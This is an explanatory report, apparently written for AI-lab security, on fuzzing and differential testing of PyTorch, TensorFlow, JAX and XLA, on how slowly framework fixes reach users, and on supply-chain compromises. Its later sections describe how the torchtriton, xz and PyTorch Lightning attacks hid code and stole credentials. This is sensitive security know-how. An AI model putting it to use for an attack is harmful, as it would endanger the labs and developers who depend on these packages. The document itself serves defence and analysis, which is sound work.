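A fuzzer that sent random inputs to a framework would mostly get error messages, because each operator accepts only certain inputs. Multiplying two matrices, for example, requires the first to have as many columns as the second has rows. The fuzzer has to generate inputs that follow such rules but are unusual enough to expose a bug.

One solution is to write the rules as equations. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, did this for operators such as convolution, which slides a small grid of weights (the kernel) over an image. The height of the output is

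(H + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

where H is the input height, P the padding at each edge, K the kernel height, D the spacing between the kernel's points and S the step size. With H = 128, P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, the output height is 126. A solver, which is a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of equations, picks the values. The fuzzer then forbids values it has already used, so that the next solution is different. Two of the researchers needed about a month to extract 45 such rules from the documentation.

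*Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to learn the rules for valid inputs and a solver to generate inputs that follow them. About 98 percent of its PyTorch inputs and 99 percent of its TensorFlow inputs were valid. The tool found 26 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 18 and fixed one when the paper appeared.

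Testing one operator at a time misses bugs that appear only when operators interact. For example, PyTorch's `frexp` function splits numbers into fractions and whole-number exponents. Multiplying the two results together worked in PyTorch's ordinary mode but crashed its compiler. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *May the Feedback Be with You!*, found this bug with FUEL, a fuzzer that generates small complete models. One language model writes each test, and another studies the result and suggests what to try next. FUEL also tries to repair invalid tests. In one experiment it repaired 121 of 228, and two of the repaired tests exposed new bugs.

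### Recognizing a wrong answer

The tester also has to recognize wrong results without knowing the correct ones, because nobody has worked out the correct output of a randomly generated model. Differential testing avoids the need for a known answer by running the same calculation on two implementations and treating disagreement as a sign of a bug.

Suppose a program averages 1, 2, 3 and 6, which should give 3. The table shows what different versions of it would return if PyTorch contained each of three invented mistakes.

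| Mistake in PyTorch | PyTorch on CPU | PyTorch on GPU | PyTorch compiled for CPU | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU kernel skips the last number | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| The compiler drops the division | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| The formula divides by 3 instead of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Comparing CPU with GPU results exposes the skipped number, and comparing compiled with uncompiled code exposes the missing division. Only a comparison with TensorFlow exposes the wrong formula, because every version of PyTorch returns the same wrong answer.

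A disagreement between frameworks doesn't show which implementation is wrong. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, checked disagreements against official specifications and, where possible, against the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy, rather than assuming that the majority was right.

Two correct implementations can also disagree because computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Testers therefore ignore small differences. FUEL ignored differences of up to 0.001 plus 0.1 percent of the value, which is 0.002 for a result of 1 and about 1 for a result of 1,000. PyTorch's developers still rejected five of its reports because the differences were too small to matter.

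False alarms can make developers stop reading reports. In *XLA from the Trenches*, a paper from Google, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) warn that even a 5 percent false-alarm rate is fatal. One common cause is an input for which the operation has no valid answer, such as a negative number when taking a square root. Both implementations correctly return NaN ("not a number"), but NaN does not equal itself, so a simple comparison reports a mismatch. Google's tool works backwards through the calculation to choose inputs that avoid this.

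### What researchers found in PyTorch and TensorFlow

FUEL found 98 bugs in PyTorch, of which developers had confirmed 87 and fixed 53 when the study appeared. It also found six in TensorFlow; developers had confirmed all six but fixed none. The hosted language model cost about $41 for the whole evaluation, or 39 cents per bug, not counting the researchers' time or their own GPUs.

Running more tests did not necessarily find more bugs. In a 24-hour comparison on PyTorch, FUEL ran 3,587 tests and found eight bugs. An older fuzzer, NeuRI, ran 632,310 tests and found two. TitanFuzz, an early fuzzer based on language models, ran 40,721 and found no new bugs.

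One of the bugs FUEL found became CVE-2025-46148. The test model pads a block of numbers, flattens it into a list, splits the list in half and subtracts one half from the other. At one position in the result, PyTorch's ordinary mode returned −1.7754 and the compiled version returned −2.3608. The compiler had merged the operations into one and wrongly assumed that a value it used to find positions in the list could never be zero. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority and fixed it.

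GPU-Fuzz looked for memory errors instead of wrong answers. It ran each operator under an NVIDIA tool that reports improper memory access, and found seven previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. Seven of the 13 were improper reads or writes, and five of these, all in PyTorch, corrupted memory without producing an error message. Most of the other six bugs stopped the program. The researchers tested PyTorch 2.3.1, already an old release when they published.

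Tools can also find bugs without running the framework. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Phoenix, a tool that uses language models to follow a tensor's properties, such as its shape and number format, from PyTorch's Python code into the C++ and GPU code beneath. The models learned what to look for from 40 earlier PyTorch fixes and 16 general types of security weakness. Of Phoenix's 36 alarms, 31 were real bugs. Maintainers confirmed 26 of these and accepted 20 of the researchers' patches. Two conventional code scanners produced 390 alarms in total, of which only one was real.

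One of the Phoenix bugs was a missing pair of parentheses in code that calculated how many communication channels fit in a buffer. If each channel needs 4 bytes for each of 8 processes, a 4,096-byte buffer has room for 4,096 / (4 × 8) = 128 channels. Without the parentheses, the code divides by 4 and then multiplies by 8, which gives 8,192. PyTorch might then have accepted a channel number far outside the buffer. A fuzzer could trigger this bug only on a particular multi-GPU setup.

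The researchers also ran two fuzzers on PyTorch, which together found 20 different bugs, only one of which was among the 31 that Phoenix found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. The same method gives an estimate of 31 × 20 / 1 = 620 bugs. But the two fuzzers found 12 and 15 bugs, with seven in common, and comparing them with each other gives only about 26. Neither estimate is reliable, because the method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, and the first estimate also depends on a single shared bug. The gap between them suggests that similar tools find the same bugs because they search the same places. If one tool stops finding bugs, a different kind of tool may still find many.

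### JAX and XLA

Researchers have published less about JAX than about PyTorch and TensorFlow. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries*, tested how PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and a smaller framework called OneFlow compute the gradients used in training. They found 173 bugs, 144 of which developers confirmed. No existing fuzzer had detected any of the confirmed bugs in automatic differentiation.

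Slopes are easier to check than most results because a tester can estimate them by changing a parameter slightly. In the earlier one-parameter example, raising w from 3 to 3.001 raises the squared error from 1 to 1.004004. Dividing the increase by 0.001 gives 4.004, which is close to the correct slope of 4, so a tester would notice a faulty slope of 3.6.

Duan and colleagues found bugs in JAX by comparing it with other frameworks. One involved a Toeplitz matrix, in which each diagonal repeats a single number. A NaN in the input should have appeared only on the main diagonal, but JAX filled the entire matrix with it. JAX's developers fixed the bug.

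The largest set of results for JAX's underlying software comes from Google. Cano and colleagues report that their testing led to fixes for more than 142 bugs in the version of XLA that compiles for TPUs, with another 103 under review. The vast majority of the fixed bugs produced wrong numbers without raising an error. Google's existing test suite had missed them, despite having more than 40,000 test definitions that expand into over a million test runs across different chips.

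Google tests both artificial programs it generates and operations taken from its real workloads. It already had software that tries many ways of compiling each operation to find the fastest, so engineers added a check that all the versions give the same result. AI agents then extended the search by reading the compiler's code, writing tests for suspicious parts and drafting fixes, which human maintainers had to approve.

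In one bug that the agents found, a compiled program that should have written a number only to position 5 in a list of 300 also wrote it to position 261, because the compiler had numbered the positions with an 8-bit integer, which repeats every 256 values. Another bug reached a customer, whose evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100 after a compiler update. Google's testing had found the same problem a few days earlier, but engineers had not yet installed a fix.

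These results depended on access that outsiders lack, since Google owns both the compiler and many of the models that run on it. Part of the many-eyes review of XLA on TPUs therefore comes from one very large user, Google itself. Of the bugs, 53 percent were in the layers that generate instructions for TPU cores, so a lab using JAX on NVIDIA chips would probably not have those bugs. But Anthropic also uses TPUs, and silent errors in those layers could affect both Anthropic and Google.

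### Does a high count mean good scrutiny or bad code?

In total, FUEL found 16 times as many bugs in PyTorch as in TensorFlow, partly because the researchers ran some experiments only on PyTorch. They did this because PyTorch's developers confirm and fix reports faster. When they tested both frameworks for 24 hours, FUEL found eight bugs in PyTorch and two in TensorFlow. PyTorch's compiler may well have had more bugs, but by much less than a factor of 16.

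The comparison by Duan and colleagues tested several frameworks in the same way. These are their results for the three main frameworks and for Huawei's MindSpore:

| Framework | Functions compared | Bugs reported | Confirmed by developers | Share of code lines run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 480 | 7 | 5 | 25% |
| TensorFlow | 293 | 5 | 5 | 27% |
| JAX | 379 | 12 | 7 | 34% |
| MindSpore | 441 | 27 | 0 | 19% |

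The counts for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are too close to rank the three frameworks. MindSpore has the most reports, 27, but its developers had not yet decided on any of them. The tests also left about two-thirds or more of each framework's code unexecuted, so a low count might only reflect limited testing.

Some reported bugs matter little in practice. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied testing tools that make small changes to existing models, such as adding or removing a layer, and compare the results across frameworks. Developers had ignored most of the defects these tools reported, often because real users would never build such models. The researchers also sorted 3,000 high-priority reports from PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore. About 26 percent concerned crashes, 16 percent performance problems such as slow or poor training,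 and only 10 percent inaccurate results.

Fuzzers tend to report more NaN or inconsistent results than crashes. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (Zou, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 crashes and 175 cases of NaN or inconsistent results in TensorFlow, PyTorch and MindSpore. Developers confirmed 16 of the crashes. When the researchers reran four older testing tools for six hours each, one found a single bug and another found none.

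A high bug count shows that capable people have recently searched a framework and found bugs, but not how many remain. The share of reported bugs that developers confirm and fix is more informative. By that measure, PyTorch was better maintained than TensorFlow in the FUEL study, even though it had far more reported bugs.

### Which bugs are security vulnerabilities?

The bugs FUEL found received 14 CVE numbers, equal to about 13 percent of its reports, but that is a poor estimate of the share an attacker could use. CVE-2025-46148, for example, is only a numerical error. CVE-2025-55559, a TensorFlow vulnerability, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but the compiler just stops with an error on a convolution that runs normally without compilation. An attacker would have to control the model's design to cause that crash.

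The memory errors that GPU-Fuzz reports are more worrying in principle, but they need unusual settings. The paper's example is a PyTorch call to average a 40-by-40 grid into an output 67,108,607 columns wide. Outsiders can rarely choose such settings in a training run, so they could probably use only a very small share of these bugs against a training cluster.

TensorFlow has several hundred CVEs, most of them from 2021 and 2022, while PyTorch has far fewer, mostly because the two projects differ in what they treat as a vulnerability. In those years TensorFlow's maintainers published security advisories for crashes caused by invalid operator settings, since a crash might take down a service. PyTorch's maintainers, who compare untrusted models to untrusted programs, usually treat such a crash as an ordinary bug. Researchers can also obtain a CVE that a project disputes, as happened with CVE-2024-5480.

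A lab should therefore not choose a framework by its CVE count. It also cannot rely on CVE announcements to learn about numerical errors, because many fixes reach users in ordinary updates without one. Reading a project's bug tracker takes more effort but gives more complete information.

### What a second framework adds

Cross-framework testing is impossible if everyone uses the same framework. Duan and colleagues sorted 2,563 functions from seven frameworks into 676 groups, each made up of functions that should do the same job. For example, PyTorch's `clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value` both limit numbers to a chosen range. They first checked that the functions in each group agreed on ordinary inputs, then searched for unusual inputs on which the functions differed. They found 72 discrepancies, of which developers had confirmed 25 and fixed 23.

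They then reran 60 of the cases to see whether comparing CPU with GPU would have caught the bugs. Fifty could run on both kinds of chip, and the two agreed every time. This is good evidence that another framework can expose mistakes shared by a single framework's CPU and GPU versions. The test somewhat favors comparing frameworks, because the researchers chose cases they had already found that way, and a CPU-GPU test might catch some of the same bugs with different inputs. Still, two older testing tools that do not depend on a second framework rediscovered only 2 of the 15 and 1 of the 11 bugs within their reach.

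Testers can compare PyTorch and JAX with each other, so labs that use one framework slightly help users of the other. If every lab moved to PyTorch, PyTorch's developers would lose some of that scrutiny when a bug in the framework could do the most damage.

The second implementation does not have to be a framework that labs train on. One of the seven in the study was Chainer, which supplied 208 of the matched functions even though its developers stopped adding features years ago. Google checks XLA against a slow, simple reference program that performs each operation without optimizing it. A small reference library could provide much of the benefit of a rival framework, but only if somebody maintained it and kept adding new operators.

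### Rerunning a training step on a second implementation

A lab can check its own training the same way by saving the model's parameters at some step, running the next step on the same data in both PyTorch and JAX, and comparing the loss and gradients. Random choices, such as which connections the model ignores during that step, would have to match. If the gradients for one layer differed by 10 percent, the lab would know something was wrong even though the model was still improving.

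If the second implementation takes ten times as long and the lab checks one step in every thousand, the checks add about 1 percent to the computing work. Writing a second version of the model and keeping it up to date is a larger burden, especially for a lab with many custom kernels.

Finding the cause of a disagreement is also hard because compiled programs are often large. In Google's sample of about 200,000, more than 40 percent contained over 10,000 operations. Google's tools cut a program into pieces and test each one separately. Within a kernel that combines several operations, they record the minimum, maximum, average and spread of each intermediate result, and save full copies only around the point where the results first diverge.

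Inspecting a kernel can make a bug disappear. In a case described by Cano and colleagues, a model rounded numbers to a 16-bit format and subtracted the result from the original to measure the rounding error. For example, 1.0001 rounds to 1 in that format, which leaves an error of 0.0001. The compiler skipped the rounding, so the program subtracted each number from itself, and all 131,072 results were zero. When engineers split the kernel to inspect it, the computer stored the intermediate numbers in 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding and hid the bug. A lab should therefore compare the exact compiled program it trains with, not a simplified copy.

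Occasional checks will miss errors that appear only for rare values. One XLA bug made a function return 0 instead of 1 only when part of its input was between about 43.7 and 44.4. A check would catch it only if the chosen step contained a number in that range.

The same comparison could reveal some tampering with the training calculation, provided the second implementation runs on machines the attacker has not reached. It would not reveal poisoned training data, because both implementations would learn from the data in the same way.

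## How fast fixes are made and installed

A bug that testers find in PyTorch stays dangerous until developers fix it and labs install the fix. The exposure window, the time between when attackers can first use a flaw and when a lab installs the fix, can differ greatly between labs that run the same framework.

### The stages of the exposure window

Someone first has to discover a flaw and report it. The developers then change the code and publish a new release, which each user has to install. An attacker who discovers the flaw first can exploit it until users install the release. If a researcher discovers it first and reports it privately, most attackers learn of it only when the fix or the announcement becomes public, so they may have little more time to exploit it than users take to install the fix.

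A shared framework can speed up finding and fixing flaws, because many people look for them and one team's fix serves all users. Each lab still has to install the fix itself, and a lab that takes two months to do so gains little from the fix being written in two days.

### The timeline of CVE-2026-24747

CVE-2026-24747, the flaw that let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory even in PyTorch's supposedly safe loading mode, has left a long public trail.

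| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 (probable) | Someone opens issue 163105 on PyTorch's public bug tracker |
| Late 2025 | PyTorch 2.9 comes out, still with the flaw |
| January 21, 2026 | PyTorch 2.10.0 comes out with a fix |
| January 27 | PyTorch's advisory and the CVE record appear |
| February 8 | vLLM's developers move to PyTorch 2.10 |
| May 29 (inferred) | Red Hat builds a corrected vLLM package |
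| Early June | Debian's development branches have the fix |
| Autumn 2026 | Debian's two stable releases are still vulnerable |

The start of this timeline is uncertain. MITRE's official CVE record, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), links the flaw to issue 163105. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5024 · Facebook · Pytorch* (2025) gives September 17, 2025 as the publication date, probably because somebody opened the issue that day. The issue's number is consistent with that date because GitHub numbers issues in order, and Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Pytorch* (2025) lists higher numbers, from about 163449, for the week that began on September 22. GCVE's copy of the US vulnerability database labels the issue "Exploit", which suggests that the database's analysts saw a working demonstration there.

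If the issue did describe this flaw, anyone could have read about it 126 days before a fixed release existed. PyTorch's developers were testing a candidate for version 2.9 in late September, so they also published a release with the flaw during that time. They may have overlooked the report. *PyTorch Backlog Intelligence*, an undated outside count, lists 15,437 open issues and 2,770 proposed code changes.

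The CVE record for CVE-2026-24747, a flaw in PyTorch, may cite the wrong code change as the fix. Alexander Lent wrote in a January 30 comment on Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24747 pytorch* (2026) that he could not tell whether the cited change fixed the flaw. On February 16 he commented on Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24747 python-torch* (2026), which tracks the flaw in the Linux distribution Fedora. He wrote that both the change and the issue number "seem unrelated", and named a different change as the fix. Debian's tracker names a third change. Lent and Debian may mean the same fix, because developers often copy a change from the main code into a release branch, which gives it a second identifier.

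The flaw may therefore have been public before a fixed release existed, though the record is inconclusive. PyTorch (2026) announced version 2.10 on January 21, six days before the advisory. Anyone can read PyTorch's code, so the fix was public by January 21 at the latest, and a skilled reader could have worked out the flaw from it before most users were warned.

Developers can also shorten the wait between a fix and the next release by releasing more often. If a fix is equally likely to be ready at any time between two releases, it waits an average of six weeks with releases every three months and about a month with releases every two months. AI Radar, a news summary site, reported that PyTorch would switch from a three-month to a two-month schedule in 2026. Version 2.14 was out by September, four releases after January's, which is consistent with the report.

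### From release to installation

Engineers first have to know that an update matters. They install PyTorch from the Python Package Index under the name `torch`, but the advisory reproduced by OSV lists the affected package as `pytorch` and shows only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2 of it. A scanner checking a lab's installed packages against that entry would probably have missed a vulnerable copy of `torch`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) uses the correct name. Its publication time matches the US database's to the fraction of a second, so the time was probably copied and does not show when scanners first had the entry.

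Developers of software built on PyTorch then have to move to the new release. In *Update to Torch 2.10*, the developer atalman (2025) began preparing vLLM, an inference server that some labs use, for the move in December, before PyTorch 2.10 was out. The project accepted the change on February 8, 18 days after the release and 12 days after the advisory. It also had to update several companion packages, including Triton. A lab using vLLM's standard version would then have had to install the new vLLM.

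Linux distributions, which package software for their users, took much longer. Red Hat's first corrected vLLM package for Intel's Gaudi chips appears to date from May 29, about four months after the advisory, if the build number in MITRE's record is a standard timestamp counting seconds since 1970. Fedora's report on its version 42 was still open on May 6, when an automatic notice warned that Fedora would close it a week later because support for that version was ending.

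Debian fixed its development branches by moving them to PyTorch 2.12. In the autumn, its stable release still had PyTorch 2.6.0, and the previous stable release had 1.13.1. Debian's tracker classes the flaw as a "minor issue" in both stable releases, although its official severity score is high. The lower rating is understandable, since the flaw matters little to someone who never loads files from strangers.

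These delays show how long a fix can take to reach some users, but they are poor evidence about frontier labs. A lab probably installs PyTorch's own builds or compiles its own copy, so it doesn't have to wait for Debian.

Some flaws have no accepted fix to install. For CVE-2026-4538, a flaw in PyTorch 2.10.0's less common loader, a researcher proposed a fix on March 7, 2026, but the PyTorch project closed the proposal without accepting it, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-4538*. The proposal was public, so it revealed the flaw to everyone as well as to the developers. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* notes that a working exploit is publicly available and lists the flaw as open even in Debian's newest branches. Without a fix, users can only avoid untrusted files of the type this loader reads, and Wiz describes one project that marked the warning as impossible to resolve.

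### Why a training cluster may lag

Some users cannot upgrade to a fixed version. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user who could not move to version 2.6.0 tried to remove the 2025 loading flaw from version 2.1.2. The user backported (copied into the old version) ten changes from the newer release and ran into a series of test errors. Another participant replied that a backport made little sense for such an old version, and that the flaw mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models.

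Upgrades can also stop old files from loading. PyTorch 2.6 made the safer loading mode the default. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki had warned that checkpoints containing whole model objects, not just tensors, would then fail to load unless the user turned the mode off. Some other files would load only after the user approved particular types of object. A team that cannot load its old checkpoints after an update will be tempted to turn the protection off.

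A new release also includes many changes besides the security fix. PyTorch 2.14 contains 2,995 code changes from 487 contributors since version 2.13, according to its announcement, which the Korean user group reposted as *PyTorch 2.14 출시 공지*. Any of them could slow a model down or change its numerical results. The Google cloud customer whose metrics collapsed after a compiler update had good reason to be careful with later updates.

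No frontier lab appears to have published how quickly it installs framework fixes, so the following is inference. A large training run can last for weeks, and engineers who pinned every software version at the start will not want to change one partway through. If a run lasts 60 days, a fix is released at a random point during it, and the lab waits until the end to install it, the average delay is 30 days. The lab could instead stop at a checkpoint and restart with the new release, but it would first have to test that the model still trained in the same way. It would struggle to do this within three days, the deadline CISA gave federal agencies for the Ray flaw.

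Custom kernels add to the testing, because engineers have to check that each one still works with the new version of the framework. To upgrade a private fork, engineers have to merge the public project's changes with their own, which takes longer the more the two differ. But they already know how to build the framework, so they can copy a single security fix into their fork without merging the other changes.

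Engineers copying a fix need to know which change to copy, and the public record does not always identify it clearly. For CVE-2026-24747, the CVE record's link to the change was broken and possibly wrong. For the 2025 loading flaw, Red Hat (2025) opened one of its reports on April 21, but Lent identified the fixing change there only on December 25, eight months later. A frontier lab's engineers could have found the change by reading the code, though that takes time from somebody who knows the loader well.

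Delaying a fix is less dangerous on a cluster that loads only the lab's own checkpoints. Computers that researchers use to try other people's models are more exposed, and updating them does not interrupt a training run.

### What a fix tells an attacker

An open-source fix also reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the code before and after the change, see which check the developers added, and infer what happened without it. In OpenSSL, an attacker could have identified Heartbleed from the new check on the length of a heartbeat message. For CVE-2026-24747, the attacker would not have to compare the code, since OSV's copy of the advisory names the two file instructions that the loader failed to check.

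Turning knowledge of a flaw into a working exploit used to take skill and time, which gave users a chance to update. The industry's disclosure convention depends on that delay. Finders normally publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner, so that users can install the fix first. In a public codebase, however, anyone can see the lines a fix changed before the finder publishes those details.

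Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that AI models like Claude Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, which makes slow installation of fixes more dangerous. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in their reputation, but it also reported that Mythos Preview ranked first on two academic benchmarks of exploit writing.

Suppose a lab installs a fix 14 days after its release. If an attacker needs ten days to build an exploit from the fix, the lab is exposed for four days. If an AI model cuts the ten days to one, the lab is exposed for 13 days, even though it installs the fix as quickly as before. To get back to four days of exposure, the lab would have to install the fix within five days of its release.

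Positive Technologies called CVE-2026-24747 "fully weaponized", and CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists a repository that appeared on January 31, four days after the advisory, as a public exploit. The listing is weak evidence that anyone built a working exploit in four days, because it is automatic, the repository is also linked to other flaws, and CISA had found no exploitation as of January 30. It also doesn't show whether AI helped.

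Anthropic advises organizations to test and install fixes faster and to use protections that do not depend on any one fix, such as secure default settings and thorough logs. Such protections suit training clusters well because a limit on outgoing traffic, for example, keeps working during a 60-day run in which engineers cannot update the framework.

### The repair bottleneck

Anthropic's counts help explain why some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers of an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview. Maintainers had fixed 75 of them, or 14 percent. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 flaws of similar severity but not yet reported them.

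Anthropic said the number of fixes might look worse than it was because many of the reports were recent, well within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, and because some fixes appear without an announcement and are hard to count. Of the 75 fixes it knew about, ten had no public advisory. Users who update only in response to advisories would miss those ten, but an attacker who reads code changes might notice them.

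Some of the 530 reports are probably false alarms, because Anthropic passed on 175 of them without checking them first. Maintainers had asked to see those findings directly.

Anthropic put the average repair time for a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers have already fixed, in which case it will rise as they fix the harder ones. For example, if the first 75 took 14 days each and the other 455 take 60, the average for all 530 will be about 53 days.

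This bottleneck probably matters most for the small libraries around PyTorch. A library with one part-time maintainer cannot handle twenty serious reports at once, however many labs depend on it. Reporting more flaws could make its users less safe for a while if the details become public before the maintainer has written the fixes.

### Repair times in closed software

Anthropic also offered companies a tool for scanning their own code. In the three weeks after its launch, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said this was more than the 75 open-source fixes largely because a company can fix its own code at once, while an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source code has to report it to maintainers, who are often volunteers.

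The comparison is rough because the 75 fixes were for serious flaws only, while the 2,100 could include many trivial ones, and Anthropic did not report how long each took. A company that buys a scanning tool has also already decided to spend time on repairs. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to a lab that maintains its own framework. Such a lab does not have to persuade others to accept a fix, wait for a public release, or show attackers what it changed.

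Companies that sell closed software gain only part of this advantage. According to Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Customers still have to install the fixes, and attackers can also compare two versions of a closed program, though with more effort. Neither example includes a repair time in days, so they do not show that closed software is exposed for less time than PyTorch.

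### Should labs update at different times?

If every lab installs each PyTorch release on the day it appears, one malicious or badly broken release reaches all of them. If they spread their updates over several weeks, somebody may notice the problem before most labs have installed it, but any lab that waits keeps the flaws the release would have fixed.

Suppose a release fixes a known flaw that attackers can exploit from the first day. Suppose, separately, that a release might be malicious and that the public would notice after five days. The table compares four policies for five labs. Under the third, the labs install the release after 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28 days, so the average wait is 14 days, the same as under the second.

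| Policy | Time when at least one lab has the known flaw | Time when all five have it | Labs hit by a malicious release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All update on release day | None | None | 5 |
| All wait 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 0 |
| Staggered over 28 days | 28 days | None | 1 |
| All copy the fix at once and wait 14 days for the rest | None | None | 0 |

Staggering protects the field as a whole, since no attack of either kind can reach all five labs. It does much less to prevent the theft of a single dangerous model, because one lab still installs the malicious release and the period in which at least one lab is vulnerable doubles from 14 days to 28.

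Labs probably already stagger their updates without planning to, because their training runs end on different dates. A deliberate schedule would be harder to agree on. Each lab would rather let another try a new release first, but none would want to update last when attackers know about a flaw.

Waiting together avoids that argument by letting PyTorch's many ordinary users go first, but it depends on those users noticing the problem. Malicious code that stayed inactive except on a very large cluster could get through the waiting period unseen, and all five labs would then install it on the same day. They could reduce that risk by combining a minimum wait with staggered dates, but they would then wait longer for ordinary fixes.

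Copying only the security fix does best in the table because engineers can read one small change more closely than 2,995 changes. It is also the most work, since someone at each lab has to identify the right change, adapt it to the lab's pinned release, and test it. The user who tried this with PyTorch 2.1.2 got errors. Labs that pinned the same release could share the work and finish repairs faster, but this would bring back some of the common exposure that staggering removes.

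## Malicious code in shared releases

Installing updates quickly protects a lab against known flaws but exposes it to compromised releases, to which an attacker has added harmful code.

Malicious code is harder for reviewers and fuzzers to find than an accidental flaw because an attacker disguises it, chooses when to release it, and may leave it out of the public source. Developers keep source code in a repository, but most users install a package, an archive of ready-to-run files that someone builds from the source and uploads to a registry. An attacker who can upload a package can therefore add code that readers of the repository never see.

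An attacker who puts malicious code in a shared release doesn't have to get a malicious file into each lab, as they would to exploit PyTorch's loading flaws, because the labs install the code themselves when they update. Code running inside a training job can read the same checkpoints as the job.

### torchtriton, December 2022

Besides its stable releases, the PyTorch project publishes nightly builds, which contain the latest unfinished code. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux depended on `torchtriton`, a package containing the Triton kernel language. The project hosted this package on its own server. Someone registered the same name on the Python Package Index (PyPI) and uploaded a malicious version. Python's standard installer, pip, gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's server, so it installed the malicious version. The attacker didn't have to change PyTorch's source or break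 into the project's accounts.

According to PyTorch, the package contained a program that collected environment variables, which often include passwords, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It also took SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it could not steal a large model's parameters. The program ran only if the user's code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default.

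Users could receive the package from December 25 to December 30. PyTorch's developers learned of it at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on the 30th, but their announcement does not say who noticed it. A forum user wrote in *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* that the code change removing the dependency was made about six hours later. The package's creator claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data (Wiz, 2022). Victims could not verify this, so the safe course was to treat their keys as stolen.

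The stable releases were unaffected. A lab would have been exposed only if its engineers had installed nightly builds that week, for example to test a new feature.

### The xz backdoor, 2024

xz is a compression library that almost every Linux system includes. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021. Other accounts, which probably belonged to the same people, pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

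Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of the XZ Utils compression library, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. The attackers put most of the code in the public repository, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing the library. But they put the script that activated it only in the release archives, from which Linux distributions build their packages. People reading the repository could see the test files but had no reason to think anything would run them.

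On some Linux systems, the SSH server loads the xz library indirectly. The hidden code intercepted part of the login process and let anyone with the attackers' private key run commands on the machine. It didn't collect files or send data, so an infected computer produced no suspicious traffic.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running performance tests when he noticed that SSH logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Without that slowdown, he might have had no reason to investigate. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor on March 29, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable versions.

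### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a separate library that organizes PyTorch training code so that engineers write less of it. On April 30, 2026, an attacker uploaded malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 to PyPI under the package name `lightning`. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the second version appeared 13 minutes after the first, with the same harmful code and small changes to evade detection.

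Importing the library started a hidden background process that downloaded Bun, a tool for running JavaScript. Bun then ran an 11-megabyte scrambled script that searched for GitHub, package-registry and cloud credentials. The rest of the library still worked. SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised* notes that isolating the installation step would not have stopped the code, because it ran on import.

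The attacker probably used a stolen publishing token, a secret that lets its holder upload packages. Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) found that the project's automated release system relied on a long-lived token. Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* compared the malicious packages with the genuine January release and found that the malicious ones came from a machine with a different version of Python. The attacker also uploaded only one of the three packages that the project normally publishes within seconds of each other. Lightning AI, the company behind the library, was still investigating the cause on May 12, when it updated the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026).

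Reports differ on how long the packages were available. Snyk says automated scanners detected them about 18 minutes after publication, when they could still be installed. Costa says PyPI quarantined them "within hours". A figure of 42 minutes also circulates, but it does not appear in Lightning AI's advisory or in the analyses by Snyk, Costa and Sonatype.

The 42-minute figure is plausible. A user first reported the attack on the project's GitHub page at 13:13 UTC, within minutes of scanners flagging the packages, according to Costa. If the scanners took 18 minutes to flag them, the packages were probably published at around 12:50, and 42 minutes later would be about 13:30. But there is no precise removal time to confirm this, so the packages may have been available for longer. At Snyk's figure of 311,027 downloads a day, the package normally had about 9,000 downloads every 42 minutes and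 39,000 every three hours. Users who had pinned an older version would not have received the malicious code.

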